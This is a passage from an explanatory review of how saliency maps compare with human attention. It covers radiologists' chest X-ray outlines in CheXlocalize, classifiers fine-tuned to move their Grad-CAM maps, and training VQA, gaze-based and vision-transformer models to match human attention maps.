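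Comparing mistakes instead of maps also works for closed models. Kang and colleagues checked which of their questions each of 20 vision-language models got wrong. The most accurate, Gemini 3.8 Flash, answered 93.5% correctly, more than people did under any viewing condition. Its mistakes still overlapped most with those of people who had read the question first and had unlimited time. The overlap was modest for every model, with a kappa of about 0.4 at best (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), compared with 0.63 between one person and the majority of the others. The researchers also compared some models' saliency maps with webcam recordings of gaze. Models that process the question together with the image had more focused maps, as did people who had read the question first. Kang and colleagues consider this comparison only preliminary because the webcam data are coarse.

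## CheXlocalize: radiologists' outlines and what a low score measures

A tumour or a pocket of air around the lung has a definite position on a chest X-ray that a radiologist can outline, whereas people can reasonably disagree about which part of an ordinary photograph answers a question. In *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, Saporta and colleagues (2022) used radiologists' outlines to test whether heatmaps point doctors to the right place. The heatmaps did clearly worse than radiologists, and the researchers concluded that doctors could not yet rely on them. Baniecki, Chrabaszcz and colleagues (2023) objected in *Be Careful When Evaluating Explanations Regarding Ground Truth* that low scores like these may be due more to the classifiers than to the explanation methods.

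### Two groups of radiologists

According to Stanford AIMI's *CheXlocalize* dataset page, two board-certified radiologists outlined ten kinds of finding on 234 validation X-rays and 668 test X-rays. Three other radiologists also outlined the findings on the test X-rays and marked the most representative point of each. Scoring their annotations against the first group's outlines gives a human ceiling for the saliency maps' scores.

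Ridley, in *Solving the 'black box'*, reports that the first two radiologists had 18 and 27 years of experience, and the other three, from Vietnam, had 9, 10 and 18. Saporta and colleagues tested seven explanation methods, including Grad-CAM, integrated gradients, layer-wise relevance propagation and occlusion. They applied each method to three convolutional network architectures and trained an ensemble of 30 networks for every combination. Grad-CAM did best, but on average the saliency maps' overlap with the outlines was 24% worse than the second group's. The gap between Grad-CAM and the radiologists was largest for small or complex-shaped findings.

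Radiologists also differ in how large they draw their outlines. *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs* (Qiu, 2026) compared 1,294 findings that both groups had outlined. Although both groups had the same instructions, the second group's outline typically had only 68% of the area of the first group's. If the smaller outline lies entirely inside the larger one, their intersection over union is 0.68. Two radiologists who agree on where a finding is can therefore lose about a third of the score just because one draws a smaller outline.

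### Hit rates for each finding

The pointing game's hit rate depends less on drawing style, because it uses only a map's highest point or, for the radiologists, the point they marked. In *MedicalPatchNet*, Wienholt, Kuhl and colleagues (2026) list the radiologists' hit rates from the original study next to those of two classifiers of their own, an ordinary convolutional network explained by Grad-CAM and a network they designed to be easier to explain.

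| Finding | Radiologists | Grad-CAM | Patch map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart (cardiomegaly) | 0.972 | 0.376 | 0.269 |
| Widened central chest (enlarged cardiomediastinum) | 0.957 | 0.392 | 0.320 |
| Air around the lung (pneumothorax) | 1.000 | 0.195 | 0.794 |
| Tubes, wires and other devices | 0.933 | 0.272 | 0.668 |
| Partly collapsed lung (atelectasis) | 0.870 | 0.406 | 0.389 |
| Lung lesion | 0.850 | 0.216 | 0.564 |
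| Fluid around the lung (pleural effusion) | 0.718 | 0.308 | 0.372 |
| Fluid in the lung (edema) | 0.769 | 0.650 | 0.601 |
| Lung opacity | 0.559 | 0.424 | 0.395 |
| Consolidation | 0.510 | 0.516 | 0.482 |
| Mean | 0.814 | 0.376 | 0.485 |

The last three findings before the mean often have no sharp edge. For consolidation, where fluid or other material fills part of the lung, the second group's points landed inside the first group's outlines only half the time. Grad-CAM did equally well, so its score of 0.516 isn't evidence against the method or the classifier. But the radiologists almost always agreed on an enlarged heart, so disagreement between them can't explain a gap of 0.60. The figures for lung lesions and pneumothorax are rough because few of the X-rays show either condition. The 95% confidence interval for Grad-CAM on pneumothorax runs from 0 to 0.5.

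The patch map helps to narrow down the cause of a low score. MedicalPatchNet cuts each X-ray into 64 square patches, classifies each one separately and averages the results, so the researchers know exactly how much each patch contributed to the prediction. The published maps are slightly less exact because they average over several shifted grids to look smoother. The network is about as accurate as the ordinary one, but its mean hit rate is still 0.33 below the radiologists'. An inaccurate explanation method can't account for much of that gap. The remaining possible causes are the evidence the network uses, the radiologists' outlines and the coarseness of the patches, which can put the highest point just outside a small lesion.

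Some misses occur because the classifier never detected the finding and so may have little evidence for a map to show. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, applied Grad-CAM to a DenseNet-121 network on the CheXlocalize images. Grad-CAM's hit rate was 0.541 over all outlined findings and 0.687 over those the network had flagged. In the original study, too, Grad-CAM maps matched the outlines better when the classifier was more confident. Chapagai and colleagues found the opposite pattern with a vision transformer, where the hit rate was 0.368 over all findings and 0.151 over flagged ones, but they also found Grad-CAM a weak method for that network.

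### Training a classifier to move its map

Baniecki and colleagues kept the explanation method fixed and changed the classifier. They trained a DenseNet-121 on CheXpert, the Stanford collection from which CheXlocalize takes its images, and then fine-tuned it on the 668 outlined test X-rays with an extra term in the loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{cross-entropy}} + \alpha\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{x}\big\lVert g(f,x)-M(x)\big\rVert^2$$

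The cross-entropy term rewards correct classification. In the second term, $g(f,x)$ is the Grad-CAM map of classifier $f$ for X-ray $x$, rescaled to the range 0 to 1, and $M(x)$ is 1 inside the radiologists' outline and 0 elsewhere. The sum covers the $n$ X-rays that show the finding, and $\alpha$, which they set to 1, controls how much the map counts. Minimising this loss pushes the map into the outline. They replaced $M(x)$ with $1-M(x)$ to push the map outside the outline.

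They then measured the hit rate on the validation X-rays, which they had not used for fine-tuning. The table also gives the classifier's AUC, which is the chance that the classifier scores a random X-ray with the finding higher than a random one without it.

| Classifier | Atelectasis, AUC | Atelectasis, hit rate | Enlarged cardiomediastinum, AUC | Enlarged cardiomediastinum, hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
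| Original | 0.84 | 0.11 | 0.83 | 0.36 |
| Map pushed inside | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| Map pushed outside | 0.83 | 0.03 | 0.87 | 0.00 |

A hit rate measures the classifier and the explanation method together. Grad-CAM's formula was the same in every row, so Grad-CAM alone can't explain why one hit rate was 0.11 and another 0.58. The explanation method also matters, since Ayyar and colleagues got very different scores by applying seven methods to one network. A benchmark that ranks explanation methods by hit rate is therefore ranking them for the classifiers it uses, and a different classifier could give a different order.

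The AUC results could have missed a modest loss of accuracy if they come from the CheXlocalize validation set. That set has only 80 X-rays with atelectasis and 154 without, which gives the AUC a standard error of about 0.03.

A larger experiment shows that this fine-tuning does not always preserve accuracy. Baniecki and colleagues fine-tuned three other networks (a DenseNet-201 and two kinds of vision transformer) with four other explanation methods, with and without earlier training on medical images, for a total of 24 combinations, each with an inside and an outside version. In one transformer combination, the two versions had nearly the same AUC (0.724 and 0.723), but their rank accuracy, the share of the highest-ranked pixels that lie in the outline, differed by 0.243. In 8 of the 24 combinations, however, the two versions' AUCs differed by more than 0.05, and in 18 of the 24 the inside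 version was more accurate. Fine-tuning barely changed the maps from layer-wise relevance propagation. Baniecki and colleagues attribute this to the training, which worked poorly for that method, so the result does not show that relevance propagation resists manipulation.

It may not matter to a doctor looking at a heatmap whether the classifier or Grad-CAM misplaced the bright spot. Harvard Medical School's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time* presents the original study as a warning about clinical use, and that warning holds for the pipelines Saporta and colleagues tested. Developers, however, need to know the cause to decide whether to retrain the classifier or replace the explanation method.

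### Did the classifier change, or only its map?

After fine-tuning, the outside version may recognise atelectasis from signs elsewhere on the X-ray, in which case its map is accurate. Or it may still use the collapsed part of the lung, in which case only the map has changed.

Grad-CAM's mathematics does not settle this. DenseNet-121 normally averages its last grid of features over all positions before computing the class score. Chapagai and colleagues point out that, for such a network, the map $M_c$ (before Grad-CAM sets negative values to zero) adds up to the score for class $c$:

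$$\sum_{u,v} M_c(u,v) = HW\,(z_c-b_c)$$

Here $H$ and $W$ are the height and width of the grid, $z_c$ is the score and $b_c$ is a constant. The map therefore correctly shows how much each cell of the last grid contributes to the score. But each cell's value depends on a large part of the image, not just the pixels beneath it.

Suppose the last grid has four cells, and the first one lies over the diseased part of the lung. If the cells contribute 6, 0, 0 and 0, the average is 1.5. Fine-tuning could change the earlier layers so that they pass the same information to the other three cells instead, and the contributions become 0, 2, 2 and 2. The average is still 1.5, and the prediction depends on the same pixels, but the highest point of the map is now outside the outline.

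The outside target makes this explanation somewhat more likely. The target is a map that is bright everywhere beyond the outline, including corners with no anatomy, whereas a classifier that had switched to another sign of disease would have a map concentrated on that sign. But chest X-rays contain many cues outside the lesion, and the training may have increased the network's reliance on them.

One could separate the two possibilities by hiding the outlined region, measuring how much each classifier's score drops, and repeating this with a region of equal size elsewhere. If only the map changed, hiding the lesion should affect the original, inside and outside versions about equally. If the outside version uses different pixels, its score should drop little when the lesion is hidden and more when other regions are. Fine-tuning can change the scale of the scores, so each drop should be compared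 with the drops for other regions in the same classifier.

The result would depend on how the researchers hide a region. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) warns that tests of this kind are sensitive to the size of the replaced pieces, what replaces them, and whether confidence is measured for the predicted or the correct class. Enlarged cardiomediastinum is also harder to test because a grey patch in the exact shape of the outline would still show how wide the central chest is. A patch of standard size, or an edit that makes the area look healthy, would avoid this. *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models* (2026) describes a set of X-ray questions built with such edits, which includes only cases where editing the expert-marked region is shown to change the model's answer.

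Baniecki and colleagues did not run this test, and no later study appears to have run it on their classifiers. *Attention Without Grounding* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026) applied it to CheXagent, a vision-language model for chest X-rays, by hiding either the radiologist's box or a random region of the same size. On VinDr-CXR, a Vietnamese collection, hiding the box reduced the model's preference for its answer by 0.568 more than hiding the random region did. On PadChest, another collection, the difference was only 0.038, and the confidence interval included zero.

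In the closest experiment on retrained classifiers, Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026, *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*) trained a network to identify the type of tumour in brain scans. An added loss made its Grad-CAM maps consistent when the scan was flipped or cropped. The loss did not use the tumour outlines, but the hit rate still rose from 27% to 36%, and the share of the map inside the tumour rose from 11% to 18%.

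Three tests of faithfulness gave mixed results. When the researchers restored pixels in the map's order of importance, the score improved from 0.73 to 0.78. When they removed pixels in that order, the score worsened from 0.36 to 0.41. A third test, which removed whole regions, gave 0.57 for both networks. Scores varied by about 0.04 to 0.07 between groups of patients, so the first two differences may be noise. Because the tests follow each network's own map, they measure how well the map fits its network, not whether the retrained network relies more on the tumour. Testing that would require hiding the outlined tumour from both networks.

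### What an outline can and cannot settle

Experts' outlines are in one respect better ground truth than ClickMe maps. ClickMe players could often choose among several parts of an object that were each enough to identify it, but a radiologist outlining a collapsed part of the lung has much less freedom because the disease is in one place. A second group of radiologists can also check the outlines, which is rare in medical datasets. For ChestX-ray14, an older dataset, a single radiologist drew each box after seeing the name of the finding.

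The evidence for a disease can lie outside the diseased area. Wienholt and colleagues give the example of pulmonary congestion, which often appears with an enlarged heart as well as changes in both lungs. A classifier that uses heart size as evidence of fluid in the lungs is using a valid sign, but a saliency map that marks the heart may miss an outline drawn around the affected lung.

Even for an enlarged heart, radiologists tend to outline the whole organ, while a saliency map may mark only the edges that show its size. This could account for some of the gap of 0.60 in the table, especially if the map's highest point falls just outside the heart's edge.

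A miss can also come from a shortcut. In one X-ray that Wienholt and colleagues show, the classifiers wrongly reported air around the lung, and the maps from all four explanation methods pointed to a chest tube. Doctors insert these tubes to treat the condition, so the two often appear together in the training data. The maps showed a fault in the classifiers, which is a reason to distrust the prediction. The enlarged heart and the valid sign outside the outline gave no such reason, but scoring maps against outlines would count all three misses the same way.

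Outlines also have a form of centre bias, because organs are in roughly the same place in every patient. Qiu turned saliency maps into boxes and compared each box with copies of itself that were shifted, placed at random or centred. On CheXlocalize, Grad-CAM's boxes met a lenient overlap criterion 59.8% of the time, averaged over findings, while the best of the repositioned boxes met it 60.6% of the time. Grad-CAM reliably beat the repositioned boxes on only two of eight findings, or three of ten with a different overlap measure. The radiologists' boxes did so on four to seven findings, out of seven or eight tested, depending on how Qiu drew the boxes and which group served as the reference. The test can therefore be passed, and a good part of Grad-CAM's overlap score comes from the chest being in roughly the same place in every image.

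Qiu's own method shows that a map can score well on localization without accurately explaining the classifier. It multiplies the classifier's map by a second map that marks patches that look unusual for their position. The second map comes from a separate network trained without diagnoses. The combined map beat repositioned boxes on more findings than Grad-CAM did. It also agreed least with the results of occluding parts of the X-ray, as expected when one of the two maps comes from a different network. A reader who wants to find the disease might prefer the combined map, but it is a worse guide to what the classifier used.

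Sadanandan and Behzadan's results support the same conclusion. On CheXlocalize, maps combining gradients and attention from a fine-tuned version of MedGemma, a medical vision-language model, had a hit rate of 39.7%, slightly above the 37.5% for Grad-CAM on a DenseNet classifier. Yet on PadChest, the same kind of map had a rank correlation of −0.189 with the effect of occluding each patch. The researchers treat the DenseNet as a positive control that passes their tests, but they report no occlusion correlations for it, so it is unclear whether its maps would have done better.

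### Plausible maps on wrong predictions

Hospitals might still use heatmaps as a warning sign if wrong predictions tended to come with implausible maps. Radiologists' outlines can't be used to judge the map for a false alarm, because there is no disease to outline. Chapagai and colleagues therefore used the whole chest region. Their score divides the share of the map inside the region by the share of the image that the region covers, so a map spread evenly over the image scores 1.

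They trained two networks at one American hospital and checked 303,768 predictions from each, there and at hospitals in California and Vietnam. The DenseNet's median score was between 1.55 and 1.67 at every site, for both correct and wrong flags. At the training hospital, the score separated correct flags from wrong ones with an AUC of 0.484, about the same as guessing, while the network's confidence had an AUC of 0.646. In Vietnam, the score's AUC was higher, at 0.618, but still below the 0.685 for confidence. Adding the score to a confidence-based detector never improved the AUC by more than 0.011.

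A saliency map concentrated on the chest can still miss the lesion, so a finer measure might work better. But a confident false alarm usually has strong evidence in the chest too, such as a shadow that resembles a tumour. Its map would look plausible because the classifier relied on a relevant region but classified it incorrectly.

### Radiologists' gaze

Gaze records more of a radiologist's work than an outline does. Radiologists look at many areas to rule out disease, so even a normal X-ray with nothing to outline has gaze data. For the same reason, a classifier that marks only the lesion will not fully match the radiologist's gaze.

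Stefani and colleagues' X-ray gaze came from a single radiologist, but other studies have used more. *Seeing Through Experts Eyes* (2026) introduces GazeX, a vision-language model trained on radiologists' gaze and reasoning, and compares its viewing pattern with those of several radiologists. GazeX's cosine similarity with two of them was 0.89, while those two scored 0.94 with each other, the highest of any pair. To reduce noise, the researchers compared smooth blobs fitted to clusters of gaze rather than the raw recordings.

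A similarity of 0.89 is less impressive than it sounds, because a uniform map can also score high on cosine similarity, as it can on Jensen–Shannon similarity. If three-quarters of a radiologist's gaze is spread evenly over one half of the image and the rest evenly over the other half, a uniform map scores 0.89. Real gaze is more concentrated, so a uniform map would score lower. However, all the radiologists looked most at the central chest, so a gaze map from a different patient's X-ray might still score well. Comparing GazeX's score with the score of such a gaze map would show how much of the similarity depends on the particular X-ray.

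*Seeing Like Radiologists* (2026) reports that CoGaze, another model trained with gaze, predicts heatmaps that consistently resemble those of radiologists. After further training to detect pneumothorax, its Grad-CAM maps mostly marked the edges and tops of the lungs, where air tends to collect. A model that had learned only the usual position of the disease would mark the same areas, so X-rays with air in an unusual position would be a better test.

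In Riju, Joy and Anwar's *Eyes on the Image* (2025), a classifier trained with fixations became more accurate and its attention moved closer to the radiologists'. The closer match is unsurprising, since the training loss used the fixations. The gain in accuracy is harder to interpret because the classifier combines the image with boxes, the radiologists' fixations and a transcript of their speech. A radiologist who has found a tumour will look at it longer and mention it, so the classifier may have learned part of the diagnosis from the radiologist.

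## Training models and explanation methods to match people

Researchers also use human attention maps to train models. If the maps show which regions a model ought to use, a model that learns to rely on those regions should answer more questions correctly. But a gain in accuracy doesn't prove that relying on those regions caused it, because any new term in the training loss can change a model's accuracy. Researchers can check this by repeating the training with maps that mark the wrong regions. If accuracy rises just as much, the gain did not come from the regions people marked.

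### HINT: ranking objects as people do

VQA models often guess the answer from the wording of a question. About 40% of questions that begin with "what sport" have the answer "tennis", so a model can learn to output "tennis" whatever the picture shows. In 2018, Agrawal and colleagues introduced VQA-CP ("Changing Priors"), a test that penalises models that do this. It redistributes the questions of an existing VQA dataset so that the most common answers to each type of question differ between training and test.

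Selvaraju, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Taking a HINT*, used human attention maps to make UpDown, the object-based model that Chen and colleagues also studied, rely more on the image. Their method, HINT (Human Importance-aware Network Tuning), first gives every detected object a human score. If $E_{\text{in}}$ is the average value of the VQA-HAT map inside the object's box and $E_{\text{out}}$ the average outside it, the score is

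$$s = \frac{E_{\text{in}}}{E_{\text{in}}+E_{\text{out}}}$$

The model's own importance score for object $r$, written $\alpha_r$, is the sum of the gradients of the correct answer's score with respect to the numbers that describe the object. HINT then looks for pairs of objects that the model ranks in the opposite order from people. If $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of these pairs, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{(r',r)\in\mathcal{S}}\left|\alpha_{r'}-\alpha_r\right| + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}$$

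If people sharpened a baseball bat more than the crowd behind it, but the model gives the bat an importance of 0.2 and the crowd 0.5, this pair adds 0.3 to the loss. Training reduces the loss by moving the two values towards each other. The second term is the usual penalty for wrong answers, with $\lambda$ set to 10.

The researchers had human maps for 40,554 questions, about 6% of the dataset. Training with these maps raised UpDown's accuracy on VQA-CP from 39.49% to 46.73%. For a model trained on the ordinary VQA dataset, the rank correlation between its gradient maps and the human maps rose from −0.09 to 0.18.

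Applying the same ranking loss to UpDown's attention weights instead of its gradients did not help (39.37%). Selvaraju and colleagues explain that the layers after the attention step may not use what it selects. They checked this by hiding one object at a time and recording the change in the answer's score. The attention weights had a rank correlation of 0.10 with those changes, compared with 0.48 for the gradients.

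Most of HINT's gain came from yes/no questions, where accuracy rose from 45.21% to 67.27%. Accuracy rose by only three points on the large category of "other" questions and fell slightly on questions about numbers. A model that scores below 50% on yes/no questions probably relies too much on the answer frequencies it learned, so reducing that reliance alone could improve its accuracy a lot. An earlier method had already reached 65.49% on yes/no questions without human maps, by training the model against a copy that received only the question.

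In image captioning, HINT changed the model's maps more than the captions. Using outlines of the objects mentioned in the captions, it raised the rank correlation between those maps and the outlines from 0.008 to 0.17. The standard caption score, CIDEr, rose by 0.02 on a test with unusual combinations of objects and fell by 0.02 on the ordinary test.

### Self-critical reasoning: penalising the wrong answers

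Wu and Mooney (2019), in *Self-Critical Reasoning for Robust Visual Question Answering*, pointed out that a model can connect the right region to the right answer and still choose a wrong answer. Asked what a man was eating, the UpDown model answered "hot dog", although its map for the correct answer, "banana", highlighted the banana. The banana region also supported "hot dog", which was a much more common answer in training.

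Their method therefore has two losses. Let $S(a,i)$ be the sensitivity of answer $a$ to object $i$, again a sum of gradients, and let $a^*$ be the correct answer. For each question they choose a set $I$ of six objects that probably includes the important one. The first loss is zero when at least one of these objects influences the correct answer as much as every object outside the set:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{infl}} = \min_{i\in I}\sum_{j\notin I}\max\big(S(a^*,j)-S(a^*,i),\,0\big)$$

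Unlike HINT, this doesn't require the model to reproduce the whole human ranking. The second loss takes the most influential object in the set, $i^*$, and up to five wrong answers $B$ that the model prefers to the correct one:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{crit}} = \sum_{a\in B} w(a)\,\big(S(a,i^*)-S(a^*,i^*)\big)$$

The weight $w(a)$ is small for near-synonyms of the correct answer, such as "cattle" for "cow". In a picture of a bathroom, for example, this loss makes the sink count more towards "bathroom" and less towards "bedroom".

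Choosing the six objects from VQA-HAT maps raised accuracy on VQA-CP from 39.7% to 49.17%, and choosing them from people's written explanations raised it to 49.45%. Wu and Mooney also tried a version without human explanations, which picked objects whose names resembled the nouns in the question and answer. It reached 48.47%, although its sets contained only 54.3% of the objects in the VQA-HAT sets. So most of the gain did not require human attention maps, but the chosen objects were still mostly sensible.

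### The same gains from random regions

Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, tested whether the objects had to be sensible. They retrained UpDown with both methods, replacing the human scores with three alternatives. "Irrelevant" scores were one minus the human score, so the objects people had ignored came first. "Fixed random" scores stayed the same throughout training, and "changing random" scores were redrawn in every pass through the data. The table gives average accuracy over five runs. The last column is for separate models trained and tested on VQA v2, where the answer frequencies stay the same between training and testing.

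| Training | VQA-CP, training questions | VQA-CP, test questions | VQA v2, validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| UpDown alone | 84.0% | 40.1% | 64.4% |
| HINT, human regions | 73.9% | 48.2% | 61.3% |
| HINT, irrelevant regions | 71.2% | 48.0% | 60.3% |
| HINT, fixed random | 72.0% | 48.1% | 59.5% |
| HINT, changing random | 71.9% | 48.1% | 59.4% |
| Self-critical, human regions | 75.9% | 49.1% | 61.3% |
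| Self-critical, irrelevant regions | 75.7% | 49.2% | 59.1% |
| Self-critical, fixed random | 70.0% | 49.1% | 61.4% |
| Self-critical, changing random | 69.6% | 49.2% | 61.5% |
| Answers set to zero, 1% of questions | 78.0% | 48.9% | 62.6% |

On the VQA-CP test, the choice of regions made almost no difference. Models trained with HINT scored at most 0.2 points higher with human regions than with the replacements, and models trained with self-critical reasoning scored no higher. None of these differences was statistically significant. If the gain had come from attending to the regions people used, training the model to favour the objects people ignored should have removed it.

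Shrestha and colleagues attribute the gain to regularisation, meaning anything that stops a model from fitting its training data too closely. Both methods lowered accuracy on the training questions by at least 8 points. They argue that the extra loss interferes with what the model has learned, including which answers are common. This helps on VQA-CP, where knowing the common training answers is misleading, and hurts on VQA v2, where it is still useful.

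To test this, they devised a loss that involves no regions. It adds a second penalty that treats every possible answer as wrong, including the correct one:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathrm{BCE}(P,A) + \mathrm{BCE}(P,\mathbf{0})$$

BCE is binary cross-entropy, a standard penalty for wrong predictions. $P$ is the model's scores for all the answers, $A$ is the correct scores, and $\mathbf{0}$ is a list of zeros. Using this loss on a fixed 1% of the questions gave the result in the table's last row, which is about as good as the result of either method with human maps.

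HINT's original results included a small improvement on VQA v2, from 62.85% to 63.38%, which seems to contradict this account. But Selvaraju and colleagues had kept training on all the questions in that dataset, including those without human maps. Shrestha and colleagues also found a small improvement when they did this, but accuracy declined steadily when they used only the questions with maps.

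The human regions did reduce HINT's loss of accuracy on VQA v2 by one to two points compared with the replacements, though self-critical reasoning showed no such pattern. They also improved the models' maps. Shrestha and colleagues counted a correct answer as improperly grounded if the object it was most sensitive to was not among the three most relevant ones. Human regions gave the lowest rates of improper grounding, but these were still 70% for HINT and 80% for self-critical reasoning. The training therefore moved the maps somewhat closer to people's but did not make the models any better at the test that was supposed to reward this.

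### Objects missing from the model's input

Reich and Schultz (2024), in *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA*, argue that such experiments underestimate the methods, because the model's input often lacks a correct description of the object it is supposed to use. UpDown receives a list of detected objects instead of the image. If the detector misses a cow or mistakes it for something else, training the model to rely on the box around the cow teaches it nothing useful. In their data, only 30% of the training questions came with correct descriptions of all the relevant objects.

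Researchers also usually choose which objects to emphasise by location alone, which can include objects that overlap with the relevant one. Matching by location alone selected an average of 5.4 objects per question. When Reich and Schultz also required an object's name and attributes to match, the average fell to 2.6.

They used a version of GQA that Ying and colleagues rearranged in 2022 in the same way as VQA-CP. To control the model's visual input, they described each object by its name, attributes and position. In one version of the training data, they used GQA's annotations to correct the descriptions of relevant objects and add any missing ones. They never corrected the test data but reported separate scores for the roughly one-quarter of test questions whose relevant objects the detector had described correctly. The table gives accuracy on those questions when the answer frequencies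 differ from those in training.

| Training method | Detected objects | Corrected objects, chosen by location | Corrected objects, chosen by location and content |
|---|---|---|---|
| No grounding method | 55.92% | 62.54% | 62.54% |
| HINT | 54.83% | 63.43% | 64.17% |
| Self-critical reasoning | 56.13% | 63.92% | 64.34% |
| Attention alignment | 55.25% | 63.99% | 66.17% |
| VisFIS | 57.60% | 66.40% | 68.84% |

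(The last two figures in the first row are the same because that model isn't told which objects to emphasise. VisFIS combines several losses with extra training examples in which relevant or irrelevant objects have been altered.)

With the usual detected objects, HINT made the model slightly worse, so its large gain on VQA-CP did not carry over to this dataset. With corrected objects chosen by location and content, every method helped, adding 1.6 to 6.3 points. Attention alignment, which had failed in the HINT study, helped more than HINT did. However, correcting the objects alone added 6.6 points, more than any method added afterwards.

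Two results suggest that regularisation can't explain all of these gains. First, choosing the objects more accurately improved every method, although by only 0.4 points for self-critical reasoning and 0.7 for HINT. Second, VisFIS raised accuracy from 78.78% to 81.37% on questions where the relevant objects were visible and the answer frequencies matched those in training, so relying less on common answers should not have helped.

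This partly answers Shrestha and colleagues by showing that training a model to use the relevant objects can help when those objects are in its input. But the comparison has no random-region condition, so it doesn't show how much of each gain depends on choosing the right objects. The relevant objects also came from GQA's annotations, not from where people looked. *On the Role of Visual Grounding in VQA* (2024) adds that tests with changed answer frequencies can contain shortcuts of their own, so a model can do well on them without using the relevant part of the image. This makes the link between grounding and accuracy hard to establish.

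### Gaze training for vision-language models

In *Gaze-VLM*, Pani and Yang (2025) trained vision-language models on video from head-mounted cameras that also recorded the wearer's gaze. The models had to describe what the wearer was doing or would do in the next two seconds. Gaze might be especially useful here because people tend to look at an object before they reach for it.

The researchers converted the gaze into a heatmap $H$ over the image patches and added a penalty to the usual loss for generating text:

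$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(A\,\|\,H) = \sum_i A_i\log\frac{A_i}{H_i}$$

$A_i$ is the model's attention to patch $i$. The penalty is large when the model attends to a patch that the wearer hardly looked at. The model needs gaze only in training, so it can later run on ordinary video.

After this training, 68% of the ten patches with the most attention fell within the area of human gaze, up from 42%. Pani and Yang scored each description by its similarity in meaning to a reference description written by GPT-4V. The average score for predictions of the next action rose by 0.09 to 0.10 in all five models tested. Made-up content appeared in 28 of 200 descriptions, down from 41, although a difference of that size could be due to chance.

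They did not try shuffled or random gaze, so the study can't rule out the explanation that Shrestha and colleagues found for HINT. It does include several other comparisons, here for predictions by OpenFlamingo:

| Version | Similarity to the reference |
|---|---|
| Original model | 0.653 |
| Extra attention layers, no gaze | 0.670 |
| Gaze drawn on the video frames | 0.687 |
| Gaze coordinates given as text | 0.702 |
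| Gaze penalty, one gaze point per frame | 0.651 |
| Gaze penalty, gaze points from 200 milliseconds | 0.751 |

The extra layers explain little of the gain. The gaze penalty had no effect when each heatmap came from a single gaze point. This is surprising because a fixation lasts about 200 milliseconds, so the additional points would often come from the same fixation and add little information about what the person was looking at. Pani and Yang suggest that single points are noisy, particularly when the eye is moving, and confine the model's attention to too small an area. If so, part of the benefit may depend on the heatmap's shape as well as its position. Training with gaze from a different video would help separate these effects, because it would keep the heatmaps' shape and any general tendency to look at the middle of the frame, but remove the link to particular objects.

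### A vision transformer with a shuffled control

In a 2026 study, Knights used the mouse-based SALICON maps to train a vision transformer that classifies photographs. The training changed only the layers that compute attention, about a third of the network's parameters. One part of the loss moved the attention rollout map towards the human map, and the other kept the final token, which the network uses to classify the photograph, close to its original value. A shuffled control network was trained the same way, except that each photograph was paired with the human map of a different one.

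The network trained on the correct maps matched people better than both the original and the control on all five measures. Knights also measured three habits of human attention: favouring living things, favouring small objects and concentrating on a small part of the image. The table shows the difference in attention density for the first two and the change in entropy for the third, where lower entropy means more concentrated attention.

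| Map | Living minus non-living | Small minus large | Change in entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 0.021 | −0.007 | 0 |
| Trained on shuffled maps | 0.025 | −0.0004 | −0.012 |
| Trained on correct maps | 0.029 | 0.009 | −0.043 |
| People | 0.077 | 0.030 | −0.43 |

The shuffled maps produced about half of the increased preference for living things and about 40% of the shift towards small objects. These parts of the change can't come from what people looked at in a particular photograph, but may come from general features of human maps, such as centre bias. The rest depends on having the correct map, so the comparison with shuffled maps provides better evidence than a comparison with the original network alone. Even so, the trained network remained much closer to the original than to people.

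Classification accuracy hardly changed, either on ordinary photographs or on two harder tests. Knights concludes that a network can become more human-like without losing accuracy. But matching human attention did not improve accuracy either, and the loss discouraged changes to the token that determines the answer. The rollout map could have changed while the network continued to rely on much the same pixels, as with the chest X-ray classifiers that Baniecki and colleagues trained to put their maps inside or outside an outline. Covering the regions that gained or lost attention, and comparing the effect on the original and trained networks, would test this.

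The result may also depend on the type of network. When Knights tried a similar procedure on ResNet-50, using Grad-CAM maps, the Pearson correlation with human maps fell from 0.39 to 0.11 and ImageNet accuracy fell from 80.3% to 68.7%. The neural harmonizer, which used ClickMe maps and input gradients, had improved both agreement with human maps and accuracy for ResNet-50, so such training does not always harm convolutional networks.

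### Changing the explanation and leaving the model alone

Researchers can also leave the model unchanged and adjust the explanation method so that its maps look more like human attention maps. Liu and colleagues did this for vehicle detectors after finding that human gaze maps were often more faithful to the detectors than existing saliency maps were.

They tested two detectors, YOLO-v5s and Faster R-CNN, on two sets of 160 street scenes. The gaze data came from people searching for vehicles, 49 for one set and 27 for the other. In one test, the researchers replaced parts of the scene with random colours, following each map's order of importance. In the other, they inserted the parts into a black image in the same order. They recorded how the detector's confidence changed, and stopped each test when the altered area equalled the total area of the boxes the detector had drawn.

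Human maps did better than the saliency maps on most insertion tests and on deletion for YOLO-v5s, but two gradient-based methods beat the human maps on deletion for Faster R-CNN. Liu and colleagues doubt the Faster R-CNN result because the saliency maps for this detector were broken up into a grid, and they consider the deletion test unreliable for such fragmented maps.

People who know nothing about a detector can produce a better map of what it uses than a calculation based on its own gradients, because they and the detector have the same task of finding vehicles. Suppose a car covers four cells of an image, and the detector gets 40% of its evidence from the cell with the headlights and 20% from each of the other three. A saliency map ranks the headlights first, followed by three patches of road. A human map ranks the four cells of the car highest, with the headlights last among them.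 Deleting the top-ranked cell removes 40% of the evidence under the saliency map's ranking and 20% under the human map's. Deleting the top four cells still removes only 40% under the saliency map's ranking, but removes all of the evidence under the human map's.

The actual results for YOLO-v5s followed a similar pattern. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) report in a shorter version of the study, *Human Attention-Guided Explainable AI for Object Detection*, that one of their saliency methods beat the human maps when they had deleted only a small part of the image, but the human maps did better by the end. The saliency method had found some features particularly important to the detector but missed others.

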